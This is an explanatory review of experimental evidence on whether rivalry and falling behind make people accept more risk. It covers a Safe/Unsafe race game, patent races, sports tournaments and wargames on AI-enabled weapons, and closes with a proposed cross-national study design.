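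The evidence is weaker for the claim that gave the paper its title, that falling behind makes people less safe. The next table combines coefficients from the fullest regression to show how being one step further ahead changed the odds of choosing Unsafe.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both players Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
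| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both players Unsafe | +23% |

Being ahead was associated with safer play mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the regression (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly riskier play.

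One reason for this muddle is that players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals. Leaders were therefore disproportionately people inclined to choose Unsafe, which would hide some of the caution that comes from having a lead. Players who were far behind and expected to lose also risked very little by choosing Unsafe, because under the rules losers could not suffer a setback.

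Exploratory findings like these deserve less weight than registered ones because researchers can try many variables and combinations, and some will look significant by luck. If someone runs 20 independent tests where no real effect exists, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is 64%. A standard correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The effect of the rival's last move in the fullest regression (p = 0.002) would still be significant after correcting for 20 tests, but the effect of a lead would not be significant after correcting for even two. Neither effect is clearly causal, because the researchers did not assign the rivals' moves at random.

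Suppose, though, that the reaction to rivals is causal. It then gives a rough idea of how far one careless player would affect a careful one. Let each player choose Unsafe with some basic probability, plus b if the rival did so in the previous round. If one player's basic probability rises by 20 percentage points, the rival's long-run rate of Unsafe choices rises by

0.2b / (1 − b²)

With b at 0.15 (the rise from 50% to 65%), this comes to about 3 percentage points, and even with b at 0.25 it is only about 5. One player's careless play led other players to play carelessly in this game, but most of the carelessness came from the player who began it.

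### Earlier contests and professional athletes

Experiments on patent races measure how much players invest, not how much danger they accept. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a well-known theory of such races and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

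Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to theory. They had 94 people in Montreal run ten races each, choosing an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in every round. Average effort was about 1.7 when players were level, 1.5 when they led and 0.9 when they trailed. In this game, falling behind mostly made people give up. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. An agreement between rival states to test their weapons might come under similar strain just before fielding.

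Studies of risk more often find that people take risks when they are behind. *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010) found that American professional basketball teams attempted more three-point shots when they were losing.

The best evidence comes from weightlifting, where athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed 41,550 attempts at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. A heavier lift scores higher if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Athletes further down the ranking were more cautious than those in sixth, and those below 17th place took about as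 much risk as leaders.

The athletes were professionals from many countries competing for medals, money and jobs. Because Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition, neither nationality nor temperament can explain the pattern. The pattern also suggests that the laboratory results disagree because people just behind the leaders gamble, while people with little hope of catching up do not.

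*Risk-Taking Tournaments* (2008) reports a two-person experiment in which risk-taking depended on both the size of the lead and whether the players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. If the gambles always succeed or fail together, a leader can stay ahead by copying the follower. Two armies that buy the same AI component might be in this position, since a flaw in it would hurt both.

*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) attributes part of its participants' behaviour to enjoyment of risk itself and to short-sighted reasoning about the opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han gave every player a rival, so their experiment cannot show how many of the Unsafe choices people would have made without one.

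### Wargames with national security experts

Wargames involve more relevant people and more realistic situations, but produce far fewer independent decisions. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia formed 48 teams to advise the American president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The organisers randomly varied how accurate a new AI-enabled weapon was and how well trained its crew was, then asked each team to recommend rules for using it.

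Neither accuracy nor training significantly affected the teams' choices. In the second part of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of what the team had advised, and it accidentally killed members of China's maritime militia. The organisers then varied whether China wanted to escalate, which changed what the teams recommended.

If the two versions went to about 24 teams each, the game could reliably detect only very large effects, such as a choice made by half the teams in one group and about 86% in the other. It would therefore be weak evidence that experts ignore a weapon's accuracy, which would be alarming if true. The players came from several countries, though with a bias towards the American perspective, and all played American officials, so the game could not compare how different nations' officials would decide. No team had to choose between more testing and earlier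 fielding.

Other wargames have covered different topics. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in small battles between American and Russian forces. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Army exercise in which 14 technology executives discussed AI in cyber defence with officers. Such games are good for finding unforeseen problems, but a few unrepeated discussions cannot measure how rivalry affects testing.

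### From a £2 prize to a weapons programme

The race experiment is better evidence of the direction of people's reactions than of their size. Players could lose only a couple of pounds, and the session took about 20 minutes. Such small stakes may make people careless or playful. An official who approves a faulty weapon could lose their career, and soldiers could die.

States also involve many people in such decisions. A minister may want to match a rival while test officials refuse to certify the weapon, or a commander may overrule engineers who want more trials. The game has no equivalent of the Pentagon's testing office, so it cannot show whether institutions would weaken or strengthen the reaction to a rival.

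Several rules of the game also favoured racing. Unsafe development was always 50% faster, which is more realistic for a cheap drone than for a large weapon. Players learned of a rival's Unsafe choice immediately and with certainty, whereas states might miss a real shortcut or react to an imaginary one. A poorly tested weapon can also kill its own users whether or not their side is ahead, so a losing state would risk more by gambling than a losing player did.

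### What a cross-national version would need

To compare countries with this experiment, researchers would recruit similar people in each, preferably test engineers, programme managers and officers as well as members of the public. They would scale the prize to local incomes, as Falk and colleagues did in the Global Preference Survey, and would also have to track who dropped out. Only 340 of the 471 people recruited for the 2026 experiment finished. If confused or impatient participants left at different rates in different countries, the remaining samples would not be comparable.

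Participants would knowingly race against a computer program, and the researchers would randomize when it chose Unsafe. How often people chose Unsafe against a program that always played Safe would measure a country's basic caution, and the increase after the program chose Unsafe would measure the country's reaction to rivals. A solo version of the game would show how much of the danger came from rivalry. In separate races between real people, the researchers could tell randomly chosen participants their opponent's true nationality and tell the rest nothing. This would test whether a country's reputation for recklessness makes its opponents choose Unsafe more often.

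The losses should fall on careless players whether or not they win, and in some races on their rivals too. The researchers would need to register players' reactions to a rival's move and to falling behind as their main hypotheses, because both findings are still exploratory.

The samples would have to be fairly large. If play differed between two countries by a quarter of a standard deviation, like the regional gap in the Global Preference Survey, a study would need about 250 people in each country for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation with the same chance would take almost 1,600 in each, which is far more test directors than most countries have.

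Lamparth and colleagues had three of OpenAI's models simulate teams in their wargame. Changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the instructions described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Newer models may play such roles better, which would help when people are hard to recruit, but researchers would have to check them against real officials from each country before using them to compare how cautious different countries are.
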